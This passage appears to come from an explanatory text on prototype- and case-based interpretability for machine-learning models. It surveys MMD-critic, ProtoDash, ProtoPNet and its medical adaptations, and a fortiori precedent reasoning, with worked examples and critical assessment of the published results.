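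Under certain conditions, a greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score, where the score is the first term of the formula minus the squared discrepancy. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on the paper, also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, gives sufficient conditions for this guarantee and asks what happens to them when the dataset is very large. These conditions are very strict. To meet them with six patients, no two patients can have a similarity above 1/273, and with 10,000 patients the limit is about one in a trillion. A similarity measure like that would treat every patient as unlike all the others, making it useless for choosing representative patients. The search may still work well without the guarantee, but adding prototypes won't always help. In the example, a fourth prototype would raise the squared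 discrepancy from 0 to at least 0.014.

To find criticisms, the software computes for each case its average similarity to the dataset minus its average similarity to the prototypes. Suppose a seventh patient, of type Z, is unlike all the others. The search would still choose X, X and Y as its first three prototypes. The Z patient scores 1/7 − 0, or 0.14, while each X scores 4/7 − 2/3, or −0.10, and each Y scores 2/7 − 1/3, or −0.05. The software picks the case with the largest absolute score, so the Z patient is the first criticism. When the software picks several criticisms, another term in the formula favours cases that differ from each other, so that the auditor doesn't get several similar patients.

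Kim, Khanna and Koyejo ran a pilot study, whose results Jitkrittum reproduces. Four men had to decide which of six groups, such as kinds of fox, a new photograph belonged to. They saw each group in one of four ways.

| What they saw of each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| The same number of random images | 55% | 1.31 |
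| A large set of raw images | 56% | 1.86 |

Choosing the images seems to have helped, but the evidence for criticisms is weak. Four people answered 18 questions each, not counting practice, and the standard deviations were 20 points with criticisms and 41 without. One reviewer for the NIPS conference (2016) said that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well. Another objected that the paper compared the method only with ways of choosing prototypes, not with existing ways of finding outliers. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) later reported a slightly different result, in which MMD-critic scored 53.18 with prototypes alone and 50.64 with prototypes and criticisms.

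### Giving the prototypes weights

MMD-critic needed three prototypes to match the six patients because each prototype counts equally. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) describes its method as a generalization of MMD-critic that gives each prototype a weight of zero or more. With these weights, two patients are enough, because an X with a weight of 2/3 and a Y with a weight of 1/3 match the dataset exactly.

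The software adds prototypes one at a time here as well:

1. For each remaining case, it takes the average similarity to the dataset and subtracts the similarity to the prototypes it already has, multiplied by their weights.
2. It adds the case with the highest result.
3. It recalculates all the weights to make the discrepancy as small as possible.

At the start, each X scores 4/6 and each Y scores 2/6, so the software adds an X and gives it a weight of 2/3. The other Xs now score 0 and the Ys still score 2/6, so the software adds a Y.

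ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. An official could use it to find the patients at her hospital who best represent those in a national study. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used it to find a retailer's regular customers who best represented members of its loyalty scheme. The retailer's staff told them that 83 of the top 100 joined the scheme the following year.

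Their test on public health data used 40 questionnaires from a 2013–2014 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers chose ten respondents from each questionnaire as prototypes and measured how well they represented the answers to each of the others. A public health expert had asked which questionnaires mattered most, so that fewer could be sent out. ProtoDash's ten most representative questionnaires overlapped more with the expert's own list of ten than the competing methods' choices did, though the expert's list is one person's opinion. The prototypes from the early childhood questionnaire best represented the answers to the income questionnaire, followed by those from the occupation questionnaire. Gurumoorthy and colleagues describe this as a finding that early childhood affects income most, and cite a study of social mobility in support.

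That conclusion is much too strong. Representing a set of answers well is not the same as causing them, and the ranking also looks fragile. The *Health and Lifestyle Survey Questions Tutorial* from IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit repeats the analysis. Early childhood again comes first, but occupation falls to 25th, and the prototypes chosen from the income questionnaire come only 28th at representing income. They should be near the top, since the software chose them to represent income. A likely reason is that the tutorial's code chooses the prototypes using answers coded as categories but ranks them using the raw code numbers. On the monthly income question, the top bracket is coded 12 and a refusal to answer is coded 77, so the ranking treats a refusal as a value far above the top bracket.

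The tutorial's simpler use of ProtoDash, which summarizes 10,175 responses to the income questionnaire with ten people, is closer to what an official might want. Five of the six prototypes who answered the question about savings had no more than $5,000, which matches the ratio among all respondents. But the prototypes misrepresent the distribution of income. According to the tutorial, most respondents were in the top bracket, whereas each of the ten prototypes is in a different bracket and the one at the top has a weight of only 0.18. The prototypes show the range of incomes well, but an official who treated them as a representative sample would think the population was much poorer than it was.

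### The Bayesian Case Model

A real patient has many features, and most of them may be incidental. If the prototype is a 71-year-old widow with heart failure and weak kidneys, the official can't tell whether she represents a group of widows. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) addresses this by jointly learning clusters of similar cases, a prototype for each cluster, and the features that matter in it. From a collection of recipes, the model learned a cluster with "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as its important ingredients.

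The model describes how the data could have arisen. Within a cluster, each possible value of a feature has a score, and values with higher scores are more common. All the values have the same score, λ, unless the feature matters, in which case the prototype's value has a score of λ(1 + c) and the others stay at λ. In one illustration, the researchers set λ to 1 and c to 50. An important feature with three possible values then has scores of 51, 1 and 1, so on average 51 out of 53 cases in the cluster, or 96%, share the prototype's value, compared with a third for an unimportant feature.

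The software starts with random clusters, then repeatedly redraws the cluster memberships, prototypes and important features, favouring combinations that make the observed data more probable. A case can take some of its features from one cluster and some from another. In the basic version, the user has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

Kim, Rudin and Shah tested the prototypes on 24 people, who answered 384 questions. Each question gave the ingredients of a recipe and asked which of four to six clusters it belonged to. Half of the questions showed the ingredients of each cluster's prototype, and the other half showed a list of each cluster's top ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method that describes clusters by probabilities and has no prototypes. People were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% of the time with the lists, a statistically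 significant difference. They took about 32 seconds per question either way.

This is much better evidence than the four-person pilot, but it's about recipes, which most people already know how to group. The ingredients in a real recipe also go together, which may not be true of a list of top ingredients. Participants did not see which ingredients the model had marked as important, so the experiment didn't test whether marking them helps. They expressed no clear preference for the prototypes, even though they did better with them. Asking officials which display they like may therefore be a poor way to find out which one they understand.

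### Rare groups

Criticisms should reveal the people whom the prototypes miss. They did so with seven patients, but they may not in a large dataset. Suppose a case base holds 5,700 patients of type X, 4,250 of type Y and 50 of type Z, with the same similarity scores as before. MMD-critic's first ten prototypes would be six Xs and four Ys. Each Z scores 0.005, because Zs make up 0.5% of the dataset and none of the prototypes. Each X scores −0.03, because Xs make up 57% of the dataset and 60% of the prototypes, and each Y scores 0.025. If the auditor asks for two criticisms, she gets an X and a Y. A small group can be missing from both the prototypes and the criticisms because the score depends on how common a type of patient is, as well as on how badly the prototypes represent it.

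ProtoDash would do better in this example. Its first two prototypes would be an X and a Y, and its third would be a Z with a weight of 0.005. But real patients of the same type differ from each other, so several more Xs and Ys might come before the first Z. A reader may well also ignore a prototype with so small a weight.

Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uniform Prototype Selection via Partial Optimal Transport with Submodular Guarantees* that weighted prototypes are hard for people to interpret and that minority classes usually get the low weights. Their method weights all prototypes equally, and they report that in classification tests it represents minority classes better without reducing accuracy on the majority classes. But equal weights can overrepresent small groups. If Zs make up 0.5% of the patients and one of ten equally weighted prototypes is a Z, that group takes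 up a tenth of the display.

An auditor who already suspects that a model treats some group badly can avoid the problem by summarizing that group separately. This doesn't help with groups nobody has thought of, which a summary would be most useful for finding.

### Describing the data and explaining the model

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, distinguishes prototypes that describe a dataset from those that explain a trained model. MMD-critic and ProtoDash, as used above, only describe data. The AI Explainability 360 tutorial, for example, involves no predictive model. If the hospital replaced its readmission model, the prototypes of its case base would stay the same.

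A summary of only the patients a model flags shows who they are, but not why the model flags them. Its prototypes can therefore mislead an auditor, just as Patient A could mislead the doctor. For example, a model that uses only the number of admissions may flag mostly elderly people with heart failure, and their prototypes would suggest that it uses age and diagnosis. The summary is still useful to an official deciding how many heart failure nurses to hire, because she only needs to know who is flagged.

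Prototypes can reflect the model more closely if the software chooses them using the model's own measure of similarity, as some methods for retrieving single cases do. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo left this for later work. In a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, two patients count as similar if many of the trees put them in the same leaf. The software can use that measure to find prototypes. To check them, it can give every patient the prediction of the nearest prototype and count how often this agrees with the forest's prediction for that patient.

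In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) add feature attributions to prototypes of this kind. For each feature, they multiply its importance for the new case by its importance for the nearest prototype, and highlight the features whose product is above average. In an example about apple quality, this highlights size, sweetness and ripeness out of seven features. They also change how the software chooses prototypes, to make the important features more varied. On six benchmark datasets, agreement with the model stayed the same or improved.

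*Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) also uses a forest's similarity measure to find criticisms. On data about diabetes and German credit applicants, the criticisms had much higher outlier scores than the prototypes. Because the outlier scores come from the same similarity measure, this result mostly confirms that the method selected the kind of cases it was designed to select. It doesn't establish that seeing those cases would help an auditor understand the forest.

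## Models that predict by comparing with learned prototypes

Some neural networks, unlike MMD-critic and ProtoDash, learn prototypes during training and predict by comparing each new input with them. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues tested it on photographs of birds and cars. Its prototypes are parts of training images, such as a head or a wing. One example of the intended explanation, from the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), is that a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow.

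### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

In the bird experiment, ProtoPNet had ten prototypes for each of 200 species. It classifies a new photograph in four steps:

1. Its convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, turn the photograph into a grid of 49 patches, each with its own embedding.
2. It measures the distance from every patch to every prototype.
3. It converts the distances into similarities and keeps only the highest of the 49 for each prototype.
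4. For each species, it multiplies the similarities by a set of weights and adds up the results. A standard formula then turns the totals into probabilities.

The similarity between a patch and a prototype is:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, log is the natural logarithm, and ε is a small number that keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, the formula gives these values:

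| Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The similarity rises steeply as the distance approaches zero, so one near-perfect match can outweigh several loose ones.

In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing. If both prototypes have a weight of 1, they add about 10.9 to the total score for that species. The user sees which part of the bird matched, the training image the prototype comes from, and the similarity score. This explanation comes from the same calculation that produced the prediction.

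### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training adjusts the prototypes and the convolutional layers together, to make a weighted sum of three terms as small as possible:

- The *classification error* is high when the model gives the correct species a low probability.
- The *cluster cost* is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of its own species, averaged over all the training images. Reducing it pulls prototypes and patches of the same species together.
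- The *separation cost* is the same calculation for prototypes of other species, with a minus sign in front. Reducing it pushes patches away from those prototypes.

Suppose a woodpecker image has a squared distance of 0.5 to the nearest woodpecker prototype and 0.4 to the nearest prototype of another species, a sparrow. The image contributes 0.5 to the cluster cost and −0.4 to the separation cost. If training changes the distances to 0.1 and 2, the contributions fall to 0.1 and −2. The image then has a similarity of 2.4 to the woodpecker prototype and 0.4 to the sparrow prototype.

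At this stage a prototype is still a list of numbers that may not match any real image. *Projection* then replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. The software can display that patch as the prototype because the model uses its embedding. Finally, training adjusts the weights in each species' total, pushing the weights on other species' prototypes towards zero. This makes the model less likely to call a bird a woodpecker merely because it doesn't look like a sparrow.

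Projection can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it will not change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the correct species has a large enough lead. But with ten prototypes per species, the guarantee requires a lead of more than 13.8, and the woodpecker's head and wing together add only 10.9. So developers have to measure accuracy again after projection.

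Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with six standard image networks that had no prototypes. On cropped bird photographs, the effect of adding prototypes ranged from a gain of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy to a loss of 3.5, depending on the network. Combining three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best models of the time, but gave users 30 prototypes to look at for each species instead of ten.

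### Prototypes in medical data

In medicine, a "part" can be a region of a scan, some words in a note, one second of a heart trace, or a few entries in a record.

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms, using 1,136 images from 484 patients. The model classifies the margin of a breast mass, which radiologists examine because a spiky margin is a sign of cancer. It scores each kind of margin by comparing the mass with prototypes of that kind, then uses the scores to predict whether the mass is malignant. For each prototype, it averages several of the highest similarities instead of using only the highest, which the researchers say improved performance dramatically.

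van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, built ProtoPatient, which reads a note from a patient's admission and predicts which of 1,266 diagnoses the patient will have at discharge. They used 48,745 notes from intensive care patients at a Massachusetts hospital. Each diagnosis has one prototype. For each diagnosis, the model gives every word in the note a weight and takes the weighted average of the words' embeddings, so the same note has one embedding for sepsis and another for pneumonia. The predicted score is 1/(1 + eᵈ), where d is the distance from that embedding to the prototype. Even a perfect match, with a distance of zero, therefore scores only 0.5. The scores can rank patients, but a doctor shouldn't read them as probabilities.

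ProtoPatient also leaves out projection. The model compares the note with a learned pattern, and the software shows the doctor the past patient closest to that pattern. If no past patient is very close, the doctor sees someone who differs from what the model used. The researchers suggest displaying the distance between the patient and the pattern, which would reveal this difference.

For electrocardiograms (ECGs), the 2025 model ProtoECGNet learned its prototypes from labelled recordings. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) instead learns 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled recordings. The model is trained to give two recordings from the same patient similar prototype scores. For a new task, the software assigns 14 prototypes to each diagnostic label, favouring those that respond more strongly to ECGs with the label than to ECGs without it. It then ties each prototype to a real one-second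 ECG segment. Each prototype can serve only one label, so PTB-XL, a test dataset with 71 labels, needs 994 prototypes. The software therefore has to use all but six of the 1,000, even if some of them fit no label well.

*An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) describes MEDIC, a model for ordinary patient records. It divides each laboratory result into three ranges, whose limits it learns during training. A prototype is a readable list of conditions, such as bilirubin between 0.79 and 3.43, no enlarged liver and no spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin. Some of the learned limits make clinical sense. For example, the lowest range for albumin ends at 3.7, close to the standard lower limit of 3.5. But the lowest range for copper ends below zero, so no patient can be in it.

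*GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) compares chest X-rays with 100 prototypes for each finding, such as active tuberculosis. It passes the similarities through another small neural network instead of adding them up. This improved accuracy on one dataset, but a doctor can no longer multiply a similarity by its weight to see how much a prototype contributed to the prediction.

### Accuracy

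The table compares three of these models with models that do not use prototypes. The g-mean is the square root of the product of sensitivity and specificity, and macro-F1 is the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall. A perfect score on every measure is 1.

| Model and task | Measure | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPatient, 1,266 diagnoses | AUROC | 0.869 | 0.835 (PubMedBERT) |
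| MEDIC, cirrhosis | g-mean | 0.689 | 0.684 (XGBoost) |
| MEDIC, kidney disease | g-mean | 1.000 | 1.000 (random forest) |
| MEDIC, diabetes | g-mean | 0.737 | 0.745 (XGBoost) |
| GRAPE, tuberculosis | macro-F1 | 0.866 | 0.993 (ResNet-50) |

ProtoPatient's advantage is only partly due to its prototypes. It also weights words separately for each diagnosis and uses shorter embeddings. When van Aken and colleagues made both changes to PubMedBERT, a medical language model from 2021, its AUROC rose to 0.847, which leaves a gain of about two points for the prototypes. With full-length embeddings, the version with prototypes did slightly worse than the one without. Much larger language models have appeared since, so the result is only weak evidence of how prototypes would compare with the best models now.

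MEDIC's results come from small datasets. The kidney disease data covers 158 patients, and three of the five models classified every patient correctly, so this test can't show which of those three is most accurate.

GRAPE lost the most accuracy, but its prototypes may not be the reason. Khanbayov and colleagues trained it in stages and kept the early layers fixed while it learned its prototypes. When they trained all the layers together, macro-F1 rose to 0.990. They attribute the gain to training the image network more freely, not to reasoning with prototypes. GRAPE did better than an earlier prototype model on tuberculosis (0.866 against 0.728), but not on a second X-ray dataset. It was also poor at locating the disease. Over five training runs, its strongest response to a tuberculosis finding fell inside the doctor-marked lesion only about 8% of the time.

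*Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) reports that a prototype model classified margins in mammograms at least as well as VGG-16, an image network without prototypes. The model's agreement with the physician who labelled the images was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Earlier studies found agreement of 0.48 to 0.65 between physicians. This comparison probably favours the model, because it could learn one physician's habits. The model's AUROC for predicting malignancy from the margin alone was 0.84, against 0.91 for radiologists' estimates, though the confidence intervals overlap.

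The main ECG results compare prototype models with each other. On PTB-XL, a model trained by ProtoECGNet's method had an AUROC of 0.900. ProtoSSL had an AUROC of 0.881 with its original prototypes and 0.911 after further training on labelled ECGs. Removing the prototype layer from the fixed-prototype version of ProtoSSL improved results on four of six ECG datasets, usually modestly.

### What clinicians thought of the prototypes

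Two doctors assessed ProtoPatient on 20 patients' notes. They rated the past patients it displayed for 23 main diagnoses, judging 21 typical of the diagnosis and 17 helpful for making it. The unhelpful ones included patients with very rare conditions. This is disappointing because the model's accuracy gains were largest for rare diagnoses, where doctors have the least experience.

The doctors also checked the words that the model highlighted in each new patient's note. They found the highlights mostly relevant for 78 of 88 correct diagnoses, but also for 50 of 71 incorrect ones. A patient can have several risk factors for a disease without having it, so relevant highlights are only weak evidence that a prediction is right.

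Song and colleagues asked seven final-year medical students to rate ECG prototypes without knowing which model had produced them. The students judged 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes to be good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for the model trained by ProtoECGNet's method. They found 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches between a prototype and a new ECG convincing, compared with 67.9% for the other model. However, the version of ProtoSSL they rated was less accurate than the other model on this dataset. Training on labels may favour patterns that separate diagnoses well but a doctor would not choose as clear examples.

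Both models had classified every ECG in the study correctly, so the ratings don't show whether unconvincing prototypes would have alerted the students to a mistake. Finding a match acceptable also doesn't show that a student would make a better diagnosis with it.

### Correcting a model through its prototypes

Prototypes can also reveal that a model is using the wrong evidence. When Barnett and colleagues trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms, it had high accuracy on validation data but relied on parts of the image unrelated to the margin. A radiologist then marked the relevant regions on 30 images, fewer than 3% of the dataset, and the researchers penalized prototypes during training for responding outside the marked region or to an image with a different kind of margin. The new model's responses were significantly more precisely confined to the relevant region than those of ProtoPNet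 or VGG-16, with no loss of accuracy in classifying margins.

A penalty on location controls only where a prototype responds, so a prototype could still respond to the right part of the margin because that part is bright, not because it is spiky.

People can also edit prototypes after training. Chen and colleagues found that when the training patches nearest to a prototype came from several species, the prototype usually showed background, and that software could remove such prototypes automatically. A clinician could remove unwanted prototypes by hand. Because ProtoPNet's totals are simple sums, the effect of removing a prototype is easy to calculate. Deleting a wing prototype with a weight of 1, for example, would lower the woodpecker's total by 4.392.

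Adding prototypes is harder. Van Aken and colleagues suggest that doctors could add one when a new condition appears, or choose a patient to serve as the prototype for a diagnosis, but they did not test this. Khanbayov and colleagues tested something similar by removing a finding from GRAPE and adding it back with a single labelled image. For active tuberculosis, the strongest response then fell inside the marked lesion 6.8% of the time, about 41% of the rate with full training data. A control experiment did not establish that this was better than chance. On the second X-ray dataset, adding a finding lowered macro-F1 by up to 6.7 points. It also changed which finding had the strongest response in 19–46% of the regions marked for other findings, because the new prototype competed with the existing ones, which had not changed.

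In some systems, a doctor can correct the model during use by drawing a box on an X-ray and naming the finding inside it. A misplaced box can make the model worse. GRAPE therefore calculates each finding's average similarity inside the box and warns the doctor if another finding scores clearly higher than the one she named.

Khanbayov and colleagues tested this check by deliberately mislabeling some correct boxes. It flagged 85.1% of the wrong labels and 16.4% of the correct ones, at a setting the researchers had chosen using the same images. If one box in 20 were wrong, about four in five warnings would be false alarms. A stricter setting wrongly flagged only 3.4% of correct labels but caught only 44.5% of the errors. On the dataset with 14 possible findings, a basic version of the check wrongly flagged 73% of correct boxes.

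The check could also discourage doctors from making good corrections. It warns a doctor when the model disagrees with her, but she may have drawn the box because the model was wrong. The simulation treated every original label as correct, so it couldn't measure how often warnings would have that effect. Khanbayov and colleagues acknowledge that finding out would take a study with clinicians.

### Should high-stakes models be interpretable by design?

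Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of ProtoPNet, the mammography model and the Bayesian Case Model, urged people in a 2019 article to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. The mammography paper gives several reasons. A post hoc heat map may show which pixels mattered but not how the model used them, and such maps tend to highlight edges, which can mislead. A doctor who can see the model's reasoning can check it and overrule it. Developers can also see when a model relies on irrelevant information, such as the type of scanner, before it fails at another hospital. The problem with the first mammography model is an example, since its accuracy on validation data did not reveal it.

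The results above show that interpretable models are not always less accurate than other models, despite the usual objection, but the loss of accuracy could still be large in some cases.

A more serious objection is that a distance in an embedding is opaque. ProtoPNet's last step is easy to follow, since anyone can check that 6.499 and 4.392 add up to about 10.9. But the 6.499 comes from many layers of a neural network, and the user can't see whether the two heads count as similar because of their colour, their shape, the light or something else. The displayed patch may also leave out parts of the image that affected the score, because convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring areas. ProtoPNet was meant to make post hoc explanations unnecessary, but it may still need them. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020)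 proposes a method for explaining its prototypes after training.

MEDIC shows that the problem remains even when every prototype is a list of plain conditions. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe a patient with cirrhosis whose second most similar prototype has a similarity of 0.846. That prototype has four conditions, and the patient meets only one of them:

| | Prototype | Patient |
|---|---|---|
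| Enlarged liver | No | Yes |
| Spider-shaped blood vessels | No | No |
| Cholesterol | 667 or more | 370 |
| Copper | 103.76 or more | 42 |

A doctor who read these conditions would say the patient doesn't match. The model rated the patient as similar because it compared embeddings, not the conditions. Khanbayov and colleagues also warn that prototypes can look clinically plausible without reflecting how a model decides. Tests without human users have examined how prototype similarity can mislead.

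Despite the objection, ProtoPNet differs from a black box with similar cases attached, because its prototypes affect the prediction and cases in a separate case base don't. This is true even if nobody can say exactly what makes an image resemble a prototype.

Rudin's argument is stronger for tabular records, because simpler alternatives exist. In Karolczak and Stefanowski's tests, a decision tree came within three percentage points of the best black-box model on all three datasets. If the tree is small, a doctor can follow every step from the patient's record to the prediction without relying on an embedding. No comparably simple model works directly from the pixels of a mammogram, so a hospital has to decide whether a model with partly visible reasoning is enough.

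## Past cases as precedents for contesting a decision

A doctor or patient who contests a prediction needs past cases that work as arguments, and the most similar case often doesn't. Suppose again that a hospital's model predicts readmission for a 70-year-old man with three prior admissions, and that age and prior admissions both raise the risk. The software shows a 72-year-old with three admissions who was readmitted. A sceptic can reply that this patient was two years older, and so at higher risk. Ben, a past patient aged 60, also had three admissions and was readmitted. He is much further from the new patient in age, but the sceptic can't use that difference, because it makes the new patient's risk higher than Ben's.

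Ben's is an *a fortiori case* because he was readmitted even though there was less reason to expect it than there is for the new patient. Dónal Doyle, Pádraig Cunningham and Conor Nugent developed this way of explaining predictions in the 2000s. Their software looks for cases that lie between the new case and the boundary where the prediction changes. If the hospital flags scores above 2.5, Ben's case qualifies because he scores 2.7 and the new patient scores 2.9. But the sceptic could still object to a case with a lower overall score. An 80-year-old with two admissions would score 2.6, and the sceptic could point out that she was ten years older than the new patient.

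### The precedent rule

A stricter version of the idea compares the cases on every feature. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, take it from a theory of case law that John Horty proposed in 2011. If the new case is at least as strong as a precedent on every relevant feature, it should have the same outcome. In symbols, a precedent G with outcome s *forces* that outcome for a new case F if:

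G(d) ⪯ₛ F(d) for every feature d

- G(d) and F(d) are the values of feature d in the two cases.
- ⪯ₛ means that the value on the right favours outcome s at least as strongly as the value on the left.

The older a patient is and the more admissions they have had, the stronger the case for predicting readmission and the weaker the case for predicting that they will stay out of hospital. The table shows how the rule applies to the new patient, using Ben, Ann and a third past patient, Doris.

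| | Age | Prior admissions | Readmitted | Outcome forced for the new patient (70, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 60 | 3 | Yes | Readmitted: he is older than Ben and has as many admissions |
| Ann | 71 | 0 | No | None: he has more admissions than Ann |
| Doris | 75 | 4 | No | Not readmitted: he is younger than Doris and has fewer admissions |

Doris's case counts against the prediction, but Ann's does not, even though Ann stayed well and was the nearest patient by raw distance. Because Ben and Doris force opposite outcomes for the same patient, the case base is *inconsistent*. They also contradict each other directly, since Doris was older than Ben and had more admissions, yet he came back to the hospital and she didn't.

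Van Woerkom and colleagues measure how often this happens. A case is inconsistent if another case with the opposite outcome forces that outcome for it, and the consistency of a case base is the percentage of its cases that are consistent. Here Ben and Doris are inconsistent and Ann isn't, so consistency is 33%.

The rule can also leave a case undecided. For a 50-year-old with five admissions, none of the three patients forces an outcome, because he is younger than Ben but has more admissions than Ann or Doris. Adding patients can fill such gaps, but not always all of them. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that no finite case base can settle every combination of two features if one raises the risk, the other lowers it, and neither has an upper limit. Prior offences and age have such opposite effects on the risk of reoffending.

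Many cases are redundant because another case already forces their outcome. For example, if a 65-year-old with four admissions came back, Ben's case would already force that outcome. *Landmarks* are the cases whose outcomes no other case forces. A case base containing only its landmarks forces exactly the same outcomes as the full one, so, at least where landmarks are few, an auditor could read a few dozen of them instead of several thousand records.

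### Arguing for and against a prediction

A precedent is often stronger on one feature and weaker on another. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma handle this with a formal debate in which one side supports the prediction and the other attacks it. Their model builds on HYPO and later legal reasoning systems.

1. The supporter cites a precedent with the predicted outcome, such as a 74-year-old with two admissions who was readmitted.
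2. The opponent points out a relevant difference (the new patient is four years younger) or cites a precedent with the opposite outcome.
3. The supporter replies that something else compensates for the difference, such as the new patient's extra admission.

The software needs only the training data and the model's output. As Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge, it therefore can't show how the model reached its prediction, only what assumptions someone could use to justify it. One such assumption is that one admission makes up for four years, and a person has to supply it. The supporter may even claim that a difference doesn't matter without naming anything that compensates for it. If the software has a reply for every difference, the supporter can always win, so winning is not evidence that the prediction is right.

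Prakken and Ratsma tried this on data about mushrooms, university applicants and telecom customers who might cancel. They took each case in turn as the new one and treated the rest as precedents. In over 90% of cases in each full dataset, the supporter could cite a precedent with no relevant differences, so the opponent had no difference to point to. On average there were between 77 and 106 equally good precedents, so the choice of which one to show is fairly arbitrary.

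These precedents were also available for wrong predictions. When a statistical model predicted which telecom customers would cancel, the supporter had a precedent with no relevant differences for 96.9% of the correct predictions and 93.5% of the incorrect ones. The gap was wider for university applicants, at 95.1% and 68.8%. An a fortiori case is a better argument than a similar case, but in a large and inconsistent case base, finding one may be almost as easy for an incorrect prediction as for a correct one.

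An opponent in that position can usually cite a precedent too, as the new patient could cite Doris. Under the rules of this debate, the supporter can dismiss Doris's case and still win. A person contesting a decision would want to see both precedents. Prakken and Ratsma suggest showing precedents with the opposite outcome and telling users when the precedents conflict, but they did not test the debates on users. The model for telecom customers was less accurate on inconsistent cases (an F1 score of 0.72 against 0.89). Some of that gap is expected, because a customer whose real outcome goes against the precedents is harder to predict.

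Another way to deal with conflict is to delete the cases that cause it. Removing 11.4% of the telecom customers made the remaining case base consistent. But Doris was a real patient, and deleting her case would hide the best evidence against the prediction. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2022), in *Justifications derived from inconsistent case bases using authoritativeness*, call such deletions undesirable and instead choose precedents partly by how authoritative they are. A hospital's past patients have no equivalent of the court hierarchy that helps settle which precedent prevails, so someone would have to decide what makes Ben's case more authoritative than Doris's.

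### How well real data follow the rule

Van Woerkom and colleagues measured consistency on these datasets and several others. Their recidivism data came from Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news outlet ProPublica published the data in 2016, and the outcome is whether the person reoffended within two years. For the results in the table, the researchers used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to determine whether higher or lower values of each feature favour the outcome.

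| Dataset | Cases | Landmarks | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 23 | 100% |
| Dutch tort law, duty to pay damages | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% |
| Telecom customers | 7,010 | 6,009 | 95.6% |
| University applicants | 500 | 90 | 91.2% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 462 | 48.5% |
| Reoffending, six features | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% |
| Reoffending, age and prior offences only | 1,342 | 12 | 4.2% |

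A few exceptional people explain most of the low figure for reoffending. A 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences did not reoffend, and under the rule his case forces "will not reoffend" for about 4,000 other people. A 49-year-old woman with no prior offences did reoffend, and her case forces "will reoffend" for almost 5,000. Neither case would have much effect on an ordinary statistical model. Because one exception can contradict thousands of cases, consistency tends to fall as a case base grows. Prakken and Ratsma found that consistency was 84% for a sample of 500 telecom customers and 48% for all 7,032, so an official shouldn't use it to compare a small hospital with a large one.

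A high consistency figure can also mislead, because precedents that rarely apply are rarely contradicted. For telecom customers, van Woerkom and colleagues found consistency of 59.2% when they set the directions by simple correlation and 95.6% when they used logistic regression. They take the higher figure as a sign that logistic regression sets the directions better. But logistic regression also raised the number of landmarks, cases whose outcome no other case supports, from 1,259 to 6,009, or 86% of customers.

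The rule also requires that increasing a feature always favours the same outcome, whatever the values of the other features. The welfare data were designed to break this requirement. The fictional benefit helps pensioners to visit a spouse in hospital, and living far away counts against a claim if the spouse is an in-patient but in favour of it if the spouse is an out-patient. In a version of the data limited to such features, none of the eligible claims was consistent. Medical data have the same problem, because very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous.

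Setting the directions automatically has further risks. Van Woerkom and colleagues show that simple correlation would rank Asian defendants as more prone to reoffend than white ones, although 28% of the Asian defendants and 40% of the white ones had reoffended. The main reason for this ranking is that there were so few Asian defendants. Their analysis leaves out race, but an institution that used precedents to justify decisions about people would have to defend each direction it relied on.

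### Who is bound by precedent?

The main objection is that precedent binds neither people's futures nor statistical models. Van Woerkom and colleagues remark that when an elderly woman with no prior offences reoffends, this doesn't make later defendants reoffend. A model that predicts reoffending from thousands of records should give her case little weight. Similarly, Doris may have stayed well by luck, so her outcome doesn't show that the hospital was wrong to consider her high-risk.

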